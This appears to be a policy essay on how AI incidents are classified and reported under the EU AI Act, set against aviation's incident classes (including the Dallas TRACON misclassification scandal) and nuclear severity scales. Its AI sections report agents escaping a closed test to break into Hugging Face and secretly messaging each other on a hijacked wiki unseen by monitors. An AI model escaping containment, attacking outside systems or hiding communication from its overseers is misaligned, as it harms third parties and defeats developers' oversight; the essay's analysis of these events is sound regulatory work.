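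The break-in at Hugging Face was plainly a cybersecurity breach. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20 and announced it on July 21. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that Commission officials told Reuters both companies had informed them of their incidents before going public. If OpenAI's briefing counts as a report, OpenAI easily met the five-day deadline. Anthropic had found its first three cases by July 24 and published them on July 30, so its briefing could have come before or after the deadline.

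The officials said the companies had informed them "bilaterally" and that they would see whether to follow up "more formally". They did not describe these briefings as reports under Article 55, but the briefings were still more than California got under SB 53. A company that thinks it may have a duty to report has a reason to call the regulator early, even if its lawyers would later deny that the duty applied.

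### Agents that leave the laboratory

Companies might well deny that the AI Act covers an incident during model development, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development on models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported in September that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how to apply the exemption to an agent that starts in a closed test and ends up attacking real systems.

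The answer may depend on what kind of test the developer set up. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in an environment it meant to keep closed. The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, which seems to describe something a developer arranges. On this view, the agents' break-out was an accident during exempt research. Lawyers cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, argued that the exemption puts such testing outside the Act. According to The Next Web, a related obstacle is that the duties in Article 55 begin only once a model is on the market.

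Whether the Act applies could also depend on where the agent acted. Risto Uuk, who leads European policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told MLex that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Uuk's reading leads to better results, because if only the developer's intentions matter, the Act covers a developer that openly tests an unreleased agent on the internet but not one that fails to contain its agent. However, the text about real-world testing fits a planned trial more naturally than an accident, which makes Uuk's reading harder to support from the wording.

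The incident's category matters more under the EU AI Act than under SB 53. Calling an event an escape supports a developer's claim to the exemption, because it describes a closed test that went wrong. Anthropic's open connection fits the exemption slightly less well, because no barrier separated its tests from the real world, although Anthropic thought one did. A developer that opened the connection on purpose, as AISI did, would have the most trouble claiming that it had not tested its model in real-world conditions.

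The Commission told MLex that using a model internally, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in their tests, might itself count as placing it on the market, which would provide another basis for applying the Act. It said it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He thinks lawmakers need to update the Act if the exemption does cover an agent that breaks out of its test.

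Under any of these readings, OpenAI also has the problem that the exemption covers work on a model before its release, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face case apparently used a released model. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's July announcement distinguished from the "pre-release" model involved. They were a small share of the agents, but the exemption makes no allowance for that.

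### The hijacked German wiki

A less destructive incident came closer to testing the reporting rules. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to one another. The Next Web reported that they used it for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity, which none of the monitoring in place had caught.

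In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to the takeover, which Mission Local dates to May. OpenAI confirmed the link on September 5. It called the incident a case of misalignment, said shared reporting standards for the industry were overdue, and promised to publish its own disclosure framework soon. According to Reuters, OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks by then.

Later that month a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about planned remedies, but he would not say when the Commission received this one. Outsiders need that date to judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which obligation the report was meant to satisfy. OpenAI may have filed it as a precaution, so the filing doesn't show that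 the company had a duty to report.

It is unclear what the reporting duty would have been. The takeover killed nobody and harmed nobody's health, and a dormant wiki is not critical infrastructure. Filling someone else's website with 18,000 posts harms their property in some sense, but a court might not consider the harm serious if nobody was using the site. The Next Web concluded that there was no obvious reporting deadline because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm.

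The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches is the most likely to apply. If the agents broke into the site, that could count as a breach even if they stole nothing, but it would be hard to call it one if they only posted where the wiki let anyone post. OpenAI's label, "misalignment", doesn't help determine the deadline, because it describes a kind of cause and the code sets deadlines by the kind of harm.

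The case would still have interested a regulator, because agents had been communicating for two months where their developer was not looking, and agents that communicated in a similar way attacked Hugging Face in July. But a deadline for reporting misalignment that caused no harm would not have produced a report in May, because deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. Such a rule would also need to require companies to monitor their agents.

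### From information requests to planned investigations

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, after the break-ins. It can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 of the Act also lets it ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses corrective measures. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, somewhat understated these powers when he told MLex that fines were the most the AI Office could impose and that it could not restrict a model's sale.

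By early September the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarised in October. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the AI Office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The AI Office's questions go well beyond what an incident report would have to contain, and they cover some of what OpenAI and its outside researchers had agreed to leave out, such as how well the safeguards worked.

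On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had broken into any organisations based in the EU.

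Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would fall under the duty to assess and reduce risks rather than the duty to report. Under this theory, the Commission would not have to show that either company's break-ins met the definition of a serious incident, or that anyone reported them late. It would still face the argument about the research exemption, because the alleged failure took place during research.

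## Aviation's incident classes and the misclassified controller errors in Dallas

California's and the EU's reporting duties depend mostly on harm that has already happened. Aviation has a separate class for events that nearly caused harm, and governments must investigate many of them. Aviation's incident classes come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, maintains the annex and published the current edition as *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024).

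| Class | Test | Must the country where it happened investigate? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers major structural damage, or it is missing | Yes |
| Serious incident | The circumstances indicate a high probability of an accident | Yes, if the aircraft's maximum mass is over 2,250 kg |
| Incident | Anything else that affects or could affect safe operation | No |

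To decide whether an accident was highly probable, an investigator first considers whether the event could credibly have led to an accident, then looks at the defences that still stood in the way. The event is an ordinary incident if several defences remained, and a serious incident if few or none did or if only luck prevented an accident.

None of these tests depends on whether a pilot, a controller or a machine was at fault. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance*, a summary by the international pilots' federation (IFALPA), lists an event's class and type as separate entries in the data that countries send to ICAO. With a similar scheme for AI, an investigator could record the Hugging Face break-in as serious without first deciding whether it was an escape or misalignment.

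### Seven seconds from a collision

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2005) describes a near collision that shows how the test works. A controller put a passenger jet and a business jet on converging courses. The business jet was flying level at 4,000 feet, and the passenger jet was climbing to the same altitude. They came within 100 feet vertically and 4,250 feet horizontally, and were about seven seconds from colliding when the pilots took evasive action.

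The aircraft did not collide, so this was not an accident, but a collision was plainly a credible outcome. The controller had failed to keep the jets apart, so that safeguard doesn't count. The pilots' reaction worked, but with seven seconds left, little else could have prevented a collision if it had failed. That makes the event a serious incident, and ICAO's examples of serious incidents include near collisions that require an avoidance manoeuvre. A passenger jet weighs far more than 2,250 kg, so under the current annex the country would have to investigate.

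If the pilots had reacted a few seconds later, the event would have been classed as an accident, with the same duty to investigate. ICAO notes that the difference between the two classes "lies only in the result". Under SB 53's loss-of-control class, by contrast, the result determines whether a developer has to report anything.

### Why investigators leave blame to others

Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. This is because investigators depend on what pilots, controllers and engineers tell them, and these people may stop talking if their words can be used to punish them. The annex therefore restricts the use of witness statements, cockpit recordings and similar records for other purposes. An authority can still release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the damage to future investigations.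 Its decision should take into account whether the records suggest gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

Courts and regulators can still assign blame, but only in separate proceedings. That separation was only a recommendation in 2008, when ICAO's secretariat proposed a binding standard in *Independence of the Investigation* (2008), and it is now binding. If investigators suspect deliberate interference with an aircraft, roughly aviation's equivalent of misuse, they must tell the security authorities immediately.

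In Bovens's terms, this arrangement divides accountability between two forums. The investigator gets the fullest explanation but cannot punish anyone. The court can impose consequences, though it may have to establish some of the facts again. This disadvantages victims, who cannot simply take the investigator's interviews to court.

Investigators give up the power to punish, and in return the annex requires each country to make their authority independent of its aviation regulator, with unrestricted access to the evidence and the right to decide how far to investigate. By contrast, the outside researchers at OpenAI had to agree their questions with the company. The annex recommends that investigators publish established facts within 30 days when an event draws heavy public attention, and it allows about a year for the final report. Anthropic published its facts and its explanation together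 in July, and had to withdraw part of the explanation in September.

### Reporting in the United States

American rules also require an aircraft's operator to immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent accident investigator, of any accident and of certain listed serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. Since 2010 the list has included some near collisions in which a pilot had to obey an automatic collision warning to avert a substantial risk. This requirement may not cover a near collision that pilots avoid by eye.

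Pilots, controllers and others can report less serious events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential and voluntary scheme that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports. It has no power over anyone's licence, so it is easier to trust with an admission of error.

The FAA may not use these reports to take enforcement action. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still find that the person broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the person had no other violation in the previous five years. The scheme excludes accidents and crimes, and the waiver does not cover conduct that shows someone is unqualified. So the protection applies mainly to slips and near misses, which an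 organisation is least likely to hear about otherwise.

The FAA also employs most American air traffic controllers, so when one of them made a mistake, the agency was both operator and regulator. It let managers at the facility involved make the first decision about what had happened.

### The honour system in Dallas

The Dallas/Fort Worth TRACON is a radar facility that guides aircraft into and out of the area's airports. Its controllers generally had to keep aircraft three miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If a controller let two aircraft get closer than 90 percent of the required distance, managers had to record an "operational error". If a pilot had broken a rule, they recorded a "pilot deviation". They could record both for the same event. If the aircraft had stayed far enough apart, they recorded a "non-event".

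From about 1996, supervisors who suspected an error asked the controller whether the aircraft had got too close. If the controller said no, they closed the case without replaying the radar recording. Anne Whiteman, who worked at the facility, complained in 2002, but FAA headquarters told her it could not substantiate her claims. In 2004 she went to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers, and the inspector general investigated.

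The TRACON reported two operational errors in the first half of 2004, before managers began replaying the recordings, and 36 in the second half. The FAA rated 28 of the 36 as moderately severe, the same rating it had given to the near collision with seven seconds to spare. Whiteman largely blamed a scheme that gave controllers time off if the facility went a quarter without an error.

The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2005) sent the findings to the president and Congress, and later that year gave Whiteman an award. The FAA promised two years of unannounced inspections. It carried out the last one in June 2005, four months after the inspector general's report. After that, officials sampled the radar data from Washington and Boston. They also asked the TRACON to assess itself, and its managers reported "100% compliance".

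### Sixty-two events in the wrong category

In 2007 another whistleblower alleged that the managers were now blaming pilots, and the Office of Special Counsel asked Whiteman about it. "They just manipulated how they hide things," she told The Dallas Morning News, in *Agency*. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) describes the resulting investigation, which found that managers had misclassified 62 events between November 2005 and July 2007, recording 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. Fifty-two of these events were operational errors, including 15 in the two most serious categories. In the other ten, an aircraft had entered another controller's airspace without proper coordination.

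The true number was probably higher than 62. That count excludes 11 errors caused by a landing procedure that the assistant manager had wrongly authorised. The FAA routinely destroyed radar data after 45 days, so investigators could not check at least one other event that managers had dismissed.

Managers now replayed the recordings, following the procedure they had previously ignored, but still reached the wrong conclusions. Measurements from the facility's three radar sensors could differ by up to 300 feet, and managers often chose a sensor that showed enough separation over the one the controller had been looking at. They also closed cases on the grounds that the controller and pilots had coordinated before the aircraft got too close, when the recordings showed that they had done so afterwards. Managers ignored regional safety staff who told them that some of the supposed pilot deviations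 were obvious controller errors.

The DOT Office of Inspector General found "compelling evidence" that the misclassification was intentional, but could not establish a motive. It ruled out the FAA's performance pay as a motive because one facility's errors could barely affect a national bonus. The assistant manager and another manager said they had seen it as their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. The person who checked the classifications reported to the managers who made them, and those managers wrote that person's performance reviews.

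Dallas seems to have been unusual. Between March and mid-July 2007, 25 percent of its pilot deviations should have been classified as operational errors, compared with about 3 percent at other TRACONs. A follow-up audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009), examined 372 events at 13 other facilities and found three misclassified. It estimated that between one and seven pilot deviations outside Dallas were misclassified in all of fiscal year 2007. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the 14 that the earlier investigation found in under five months of that year, but both figures put the rest of the country far below Dallas.

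In January 2008 the FAA reassigned the TRACON's manager and assistant manager. It admitted that it had not properly carried out its earlier promise, FlightGlobal reported. It also planned to have a separate quality office, instead of facility managers, decide who was at fault. According to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Special Counsel's Report Substantiates Cover-up of Operational Errors* (2008), the TRACON also lost its title as the region's large facility of the year. The FAA had presented that award in August 2007, during the investigation, and the number of operational errors was a criterion for it.

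### Pilots investigated for controllers' errors

Pilot deviations went to the FAA inspectors who oversee pilots. If the pilot's airline had a non-punitive reporting programme, the inspectors assumed the TRACON was right and passed the case to the programme. If the programme found the pilot had done nothing wrong, it dropped the matter. Nobody sent the case back to ask whether a controller had caused the problem, so two aircraft could come dangerously close without the official process finding anyone's mistake. In other cases the inspectors acted against the pilot. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction, though none faced suspension over a controller's error.

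Meanwhile the hazard remained. In February 2006 a controller told one aircraft to stay at 2,500 feet and released another from a nearby airfield to climb to 2,000 feet. The rules required 1,000 feet between them, but they came within 100 feet of each other. Managers filed this as a pilot deviation. But even if both pilots had followed their instructions exactly, the aircraft would have been only 500 feet apart in height, so correcting a pilot could not have fixed the problem.

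In May 2007 an approach controller forgot to tell an arriving airliner to contact the tower. The tower controller didn't notice the airliner and cleared a Boeing 757 to take off from a parallel runway. The arriving pilot had no clearance to land, so the pilot climbed away and ended up less than two miles from the 757. The required distance was four miles because of the turbulence a 757 leaves behind. Managers called this a non-event, which meant nobody had to retrain either controller or look at how they handed over aircraft.

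The choice of category also affected the statistics on serious events. The FAA rated the severity of controllers' errors and had a target for reducing the worst ones. It did not rate pilot deviations in the air, so a near collision blamed on a pilot did not appear in the count the FAA was trying to reduce.

This was a problem even when the pilot was at fault. The DOT Office of Inspector General estimated that a third of the 478 pilot deviations in fiscal year 2007 would have counted as serious if a controller had caused them. It wanted the FAA to rate the severity of pilot deviations to help spot trends. In 53 of the 166 cases it sampled, for example, the pilot had read back the correct altitude and then flown to a different one. The FAA refused, saying it already "adjusts punishment according to the degree of the violation". But punishing each deviation as one pilot's offence is a poor way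 to find out why so many pilots make the same mistake.

AI developers are in much the same position as the Dallas managers, because they are the first to classify their own incidents and they hold the recordings. The Dallas case shows that requiring an investigation is not enough if the investigators have an interest in the answer and nobody else looks at the evidence, though it does not show that AI developers misuse their position.

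### More reports or more errors

In April 2008 the FAA announced that controllers would be able to report their own mistakes without penalty. Its air traffic chief, Hank Krakowski, said this would help remove "a punitive safety culture", according to The Washington Times (2008). The resulting scheme, the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), had reached every facility by October 2010. Recorded operational errors rose by more than 50 percent, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in fiscal year 2010.

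The FAA attributed most of the increase to better reporting, through voluntary reports and new automated systems. This was plausible, because the jump from two errors to 36 in Dallas had followed a change in how managers investigated, and nobody suggested that the controllers had suddenly become worse. National figures also pointed to years of underreporting. In fiscal year 2003, the 20 centres that handle high-altitude traffic reported 684 errors, while the 504 towers and TRACONs reported 501 despite handling three-quarters of all traffic. The high-altitude centres thus reported about four times as many errors for the same amount of traffic. They had a system that detected errors automatically, while the other facilities relied on people to admit them.

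If better reporting explains the later rise, the biggest increases should have come at facilities without automatic detection. Some did, such as at the Southern California TRACON, where recorded errors rose from 33 to 189 in a year, according to AIN's *DOT Report* (2013). But errors also doubled from 15 to 30 at the Miami high-altitude centre, where a computer already detected them, and greater willingness to report does not easily explain that rise. The Miami numbers are small, so they are only weak evidence that controllers there were making more mistakes.

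The inspector general doubted that the voluntary programme, ATSAP, was the main cause of the increase in reported errors. A Department of Transportation document on management challenges said it was unclear whether the error rate or the reporting had changed, and that the inspector general believed factors other than ATSAP were contributing. The later DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) also disputed part of the FAA's explanation. The FAA could have been right that reporting had improved but wrong to credit ATSAP, since new automated tools can raise the count whether or not controllers feel safe reporting their own errors.

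Any comparison of AI companies' incident counts has the same problem, because a company that looks harder for incidents or uses a lower threshold will have more to report.

Non-punitive reporting also has weaknesses. To protect controllers' confidentiality, the FAA left much of the ATSAP data unchecked, including the reports of "unknown events" that made up about half of the total. AIN's *Inspector General Says ATSAP Needs Work* (2012) quotes the inspector general's warning that people might come to see ATSAP as "an amnesty program" that accepted reports whether or not they qualified. The controllers' union, NATCA, replied in *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety* that much of the information reported through ATSAP might otherwise have remained unknown.

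An unverified report can alert an organisation to a hazard, but it is a poor basis for counting errors or deciding who caused them. The FAA needed radar recordings for those tasks, and someone outside the facility to check them. It had needed the same in Dallas in 2004, when supervisors were accepting controllers' accounts without checking them.

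## Nuclear power's severity scale, Fukushima and Three Mile Island

Unlike aviation, which puts near misses in a separate class, the nuclear industry ranks near misses and disasters on a single scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES). Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency devised it in 1990, drawing on scales already used in France and Japan. Several accidents in the 1980s had by then attracted worldwide press attention. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), the scale's purpose is to tell the public promptly and consistently how serious an event is.

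### Seven levels and three criteria

Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". The designers intended each step up to represent roughly a tenfold increase in severity.

| Level | Name | Examples of what qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | A release above about 50,000 terabecquerels |
| 6 | Serious accident | A release of about 5,000 to 50,000 terabecquerels |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | A release of about 500 to 5,000 terabecquerels, or more than a few percent of a power reactor's fuel melting |
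| 4 | Accident with local consequences | A release of tens to hundreds of terabecquerels, or one death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | A non-fatal radiation injury, or a near accident with no safeguard to spare |
| 2 | Incident | A worker's dose above the legal annual limit |
| 1 | Anomaly | A member of the public's dose above the legal annual limit |

(A terabecquerel is a unit of radioactivity. Raters convert whatever escaped into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same dose.)

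Raters check each event against three criteria and use the highest result. The first is the effect on people and the environment. Raters judge smaller events by the doses people received, but they judge accidents mainly by how much radioactive material escaped, because a quick evacuation can keep doses low even when the accident is severe. In one of the manual's examples, police cleared everyone from within two kilometres of a damaged reactor and nobody received a significant dose, but the event is still rated Level 4.

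The second criterion covers the loss of barriers inside a plant. A reactor core can melt while the building around it holds in nearly all the radioactive material. Without this criterion, such an event would be rated Level 3 at most.

The third is defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that if one fails, another can prevent harm. An event that weakens these safeguards can receive a rating even if it hurts nobody and releases no radioactive material. The IAEA included this criterion because most nuclear events are failures of equipment or procedure with no actual consequences, and a scale based only on harm would rate them all at zero. The maximum rating for a harmless event is Level 3, or lower if the facility could not cause a major accident. Raters can add one level, within that maximum, if several safeguards shared a weakness, the procedures were inadequate or the event revealed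 a poor safety culture. One sign of a poor safety culture is a repeat event after the operator failed to learn from the first. OpenAI restarted its tests in July 2026 and agents got out again within about a day, so that event would be a candidate for the extra level.

INES excludes security events and malicious acts. An AI scale with the same rule could rate the Hugging Face break-in but not the espionage campaign that people ran through Claude Code.

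### An hour without backup power

One of the manual's worked examples concerns a plant with two reactors in very cold weather. Ice blocked a water intake, and between 9:30 and 9:34 a.m. all four of the plant's auxiliary generators stopped. Unit 2 kept running, and for about an hour it depended on the external grid and its own main generators, a situation the plant's rules did not permit.

Nothing threatened the reactor's cooling during that hour, so the rater has to consider what could have. The obvious threat was a loss of grid power, which the manual classes as "expected", the most likely of its three categories. The rater then judges how well the plant could have cooled its fuel without the grid. It had no backup power on site, so its ability to do so was "inadequate". The manual combines the two judgments in a table, simplified here.

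| State of the safeguard | Expected threat | Possible threat | Unlikely threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the plant's operating limits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the limits but adequate | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Inadequate | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The result is Level 3. Raters may choose a lower level when a weakness is very brief, but under the manual, that option does not apply here because the plant was likely to lose the grid. It did lose the grid at 11:43. By then two of the four auxiliary generators were working again, and they powered half of the blowers that cooled the core.

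At another plant, workers left four valves closed after a test, so a reactor ran for 18 days without a spray system that protects its containment building. This was only Level 1, because the reactor would have needed the spray only after an unlikely kind of accident, and another system could have helped. The scale therefore rates this incident below an hour with no backup against a likely threat.

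This approach would suit near misses such as Mythos 5's attack in AISI's test, which would be rated zero if harm were the only criterion. But it requires estimates of how likely each threat is and how well each safeguard works, and these would be much harder to make for AI agents, whose behaviour can change sharply from one version to the next.

### Fukushima's rise to Level 7

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and several of its reactors lost cooling. Under INES, the country where an event happens normally rates it. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which was part of the economy ministry, METI, rated the accident. The IAEA passed on NISA's ratings but did not set them.

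| Date in 2011 | Who gave the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| By March 14 | NISA | 4 |
| March 14 | ASN, France's nuclear regulator | 5 or 6 |
| March 15 | ASN | 6 |
| March 18 | NISA | 5 for each of Units 1, 2 and 3; 3 for Unit 4 |
| April 12 | NISA | 7 for Units 1, 2 and 3 together; 3 for Unit 4 |

NISA's first rating, Level 4, did not match local people's experience. According to the manual, a release at that level will probably require no public protection beyond controls on local food. By March 15 the government had ordered people as far as 30 kilometres from the plant to shelter indoors.

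ASN's president, André-Claude Lacoste, publicly disagreed with NISA. On March 14, he told reporters, "We feel that we are at least at level five," according to The Jerusalem Post's *French nuclear agency rates Japan accident 5 or 6*. A day later, the paper's *French nuclear agency now rates Japan accident at 6* reported that Lacoste placed the accident between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the only Level 7 accident until then.

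ASN was using data from Japan, so better information doesn't explain the disagreement. The agencies' different jobs may be part of the explanation. ASN later recounted that it ran its emergency centre around the clock for a month to understand the accident and keep the French public informed. NISA had to submit a rating, and under the manual, provisional ratings should reflect what has happened so far, even if a large release could follow. Lacoste may also have had less confidence in NISA than other observers did. In an ASN history, he recalled leading a 2007 IAEA review that called for an in-depth overhaul of Japan's nuclear regulator. Japan never requested the usual follow-up visit.

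On March 18 NISA raised its rating to Level 5 because of damage to the reactor cores. It rated each reactor separately and gave Level 3 to the loss of cooling in Unit 4's spent fuel pool. With the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant included, there were eight entries on the scale, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima moved to Level 7* (2011).

The final change came on April 12, when NISA combined Units 1, 2 and 3 into one event and rated it Level 7 based on the total release. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) gives two estimates of that release. NISA analyzed the reactors' condition and estimated the equivalent of 370,000 terabecquerels of iodine-131. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission worked backwards from radiation measurements in the environment and estimated 630,000. Both were far above the roughly 50,000 needed for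 Level 7, so the new rating did not depend on which method was right. It did not depend on combining the reactors either, because even under the lower estimate at least one of the three must have released more than 120,000 terabecquerels.

Physics Today's *Japan raises nuclear crisis level to 7* (2011) attributed the change to new data about the release; the plant had not suddenly become more dangerous. So for more than three weeks, the official rating had been two levels below NISA's final rating. ASN's rating, given within four days, was closer but also too low.

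### What the changes did to public trust

In its 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the IAEA acknowledged that rating the reactors separately had caused public and media concern each time a rating rose. A provisional rating can help people in an emergency if they understand that it may change. But when every revision goes upward, people may reasonably suspect that officials are playing down the danger.

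International Viewpoint's *Fukushima a level 7 accident*, a left-wing commentary, accused the Japanese government of waiting until after local elections on April 10 to admit that the accident was Level 7. The timing alone is weak evidence, since NISA had a new estimate of the radioactive release to justify the change. But the suspicion was hard to dispel because the same government was responsible for both the emergency response and the rating.

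It is difficult to say how much the ratings themselves damaged trust. The IAEA also found that organisations had given the public inconsistent information, that some spokespeople lacked training, and that officials often quoted radiation measurements without explaining what they meant for people's health. Any of these could have damaged trust even if the first rating had been 7.

### Coarse levels and uneven use

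Fukushima also showed how coarse the scale is at the top. When Japan announced the Level 7 rating, it also said the release was only about 10 percent of Chernobyl's. A tenfold difference is supposed to change the rating by a whole level, but Level 7 is the highest, so both accidents have the same rating. If the scale continued in the same steps, Level 8 would start at 500,000 terabecquerels and Level 9 at 5 million. Fukushima would stay at Level 7 by NISA's estimate, while Chernobyl, at 5.2 million, would be at Level 9.

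Another weakness is that the responsible country rates its own accident. ASN could publish a different opinion, but it had no power to change the official rating. NISA did not operate the plant, so this arrangement is better than the one in Dallas, where a facility's managers classified its errors. But a government still has reasons to avoid alarming its citizens and trading partners. Nothing in the record of the ratings shows that NISA deliberately set them low.

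Countries can also apply the scale unevenly. In August 2013 a tank at Fukushima leaked 300 tonnes of highly radioactive water, and Japan's new regulator rated the leak Level 3. The IAEA asked why Japan had rated this leak but not earlier, similar ones, as AFP reported in *Japan should stop 'confusing messages' on Fukushima* (2013). The agency suggested that Japan explain such leaks as a group, because a long series of low ratings could confuse people. The regulator's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, complained that some foreign journalists had called the situation serious "just because it is scaled at level 3", although the official name for Level 3 is "serious incident".

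The IAEA generally answers such criticism by saying that "INES is a communication tool". The manual warns against using it to compare the safety of plants or countries, partly because they report minor events differently and serious events are too rare to give meaningful statistics. It also states that the scale does not determine which events operators must report or how authorities should respond to an emergency. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats INES as a scientific measurement, but a weaker one to complaints about Fukushima, because the ratings there failed partly as communication.

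Keeping the scale separate from legal duties does, however, give companies and governments less reason to fight over a rating, since it imposes no penalty and triggers no lawsuit. American liability law, by contrast, attaches legal consequences to one category of nuclear accident.

### The "extraordinary nuclear occurrence"

The Price-Anderson Act governs compensation for nuclear accidents in the United States. It lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, declare an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC (1980) explained that this declaration creates something similar to no-fault compensation. People who sue no longer have to prove that the plant's owner or anyone else was negligent. Defendants cannot argue that a claimant contributed to the injury, and claimants have longer to sue. Claimants must still prove that they suffered harm, that the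 accident caused it and how much it cost them.

An accident has to pass both parts of a test:

- It released a substantial amount of radioactive material, or caused substantial radiation, outside the plant's site.
- It caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage to people or property outside the site.

The NRC has written criteria for what counts as "substantial". For example, the threshold for a person's whole-body dose is 20 rem (an older unit of radiation dose).

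The first major case was Three Mile Island. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at this Pennsylvania plant lost cooling water and part of its core melted. The governor advised some people living within five miles to leave. Lawsuits soon followed, and in July the NRC began considering whether to make the declaration. A panel of its staff reviewed the radiation data and held a public hearing in Harrisburg.

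On April 16, 1980, the commissioners voted five to none that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. They acknowledged that it was extraordinary "in ordinary parlance", but found that too little radiation had left the site. The most exposed person had probably received about 75 millirem, less than one 250th of the whole-body threshold. To be cautious, the staff also calculated doses for a hypothetical person who always moved to wherever the radiation was highest, and those doses were also too low to qualify.

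Lawyers for people suing over the accident proposed a different calculation, arguing that a child who stayed downwind at the edge of the site throughout the release of radioactive iodine could have received a high enough thyroid dose to meet the threshold. The commissioners rejected this as unrealistic. They were probably right that no such child existed, and the measured doses were well below the threshold for the first part of the test.

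The second part of the test was harder to judge, and the NRC made no finding on it. People claimed for mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, all of which were hard to estimate before a trial. The NRC doubted that Congress had meant the test to include losses that radiation did not directly cause. It also admitted that an accident even worse than Three Mile Island could force many people from their homes while releasing little radiation. Such an accident would not meet the test, however much those people lost.

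INES, by contrast, puts Three Mile Island at Level 5, and the accident has been one of its reference points since the scale appeared in 1990. The manual's example of a core melt, which closely matches the accident, gets that rating entirely from damage inside the plant, because the doses outside were too small to raise it. The rating thus reflects how badly the reactor's protection failed, whereas the American legal test covers only effects outside the plant. Both approaches suit their purposes, but someone who heard only that the accident was not "extraordinary" could easily underestimate it.

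### What the decision meant for claimants

People could still sue after the NRC's decision, but the federal court in Harrisburg would apply ordinary state law, so they might have to prove negligence and answer any defence that law allowed. They could not ask a court to overturn the decision. Congress had ruled out judicial review so that victims would learn their legal position quickly, though in this case they waited more than a year.

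The decision mattered more to some claimants than to others. Someone who blamed an illness on the accident would have had to prove the cause under either set of rules, and the low doses would have made that difficult. A shop owner who lost customers during the evacuation could show the cause more easily, so having to prove negligence might account for more of the difficulty. The NRC noted that most losses directly tied to the evacuation had already been compensated.

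The commissioners wrote that the accident showed a need to re-examine their criteria for the category, and one of them thought the criteria reflected "an outdated and overly relaxed view" of acceptable radiation doses. The NRC was already working on new rules. In July 1979, Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had petitioned it on behalf of residents of nearby Middletown to declare the accident extraordinary and change the criteria.

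The NRC took until 2000 to deny that petition. Its staff had also recommended withdrawing the proposed changes to the criteria. In the published votes (NRC, 2000), one commissioner defended the 20-rem threshold as reasonable but called the 21-year delay "embarrassing". Public Citizen complained in *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) that the petition had been an effort to help people harmed by the meltdown.

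## How chemical plants came to count leaks after the Texas City explosion

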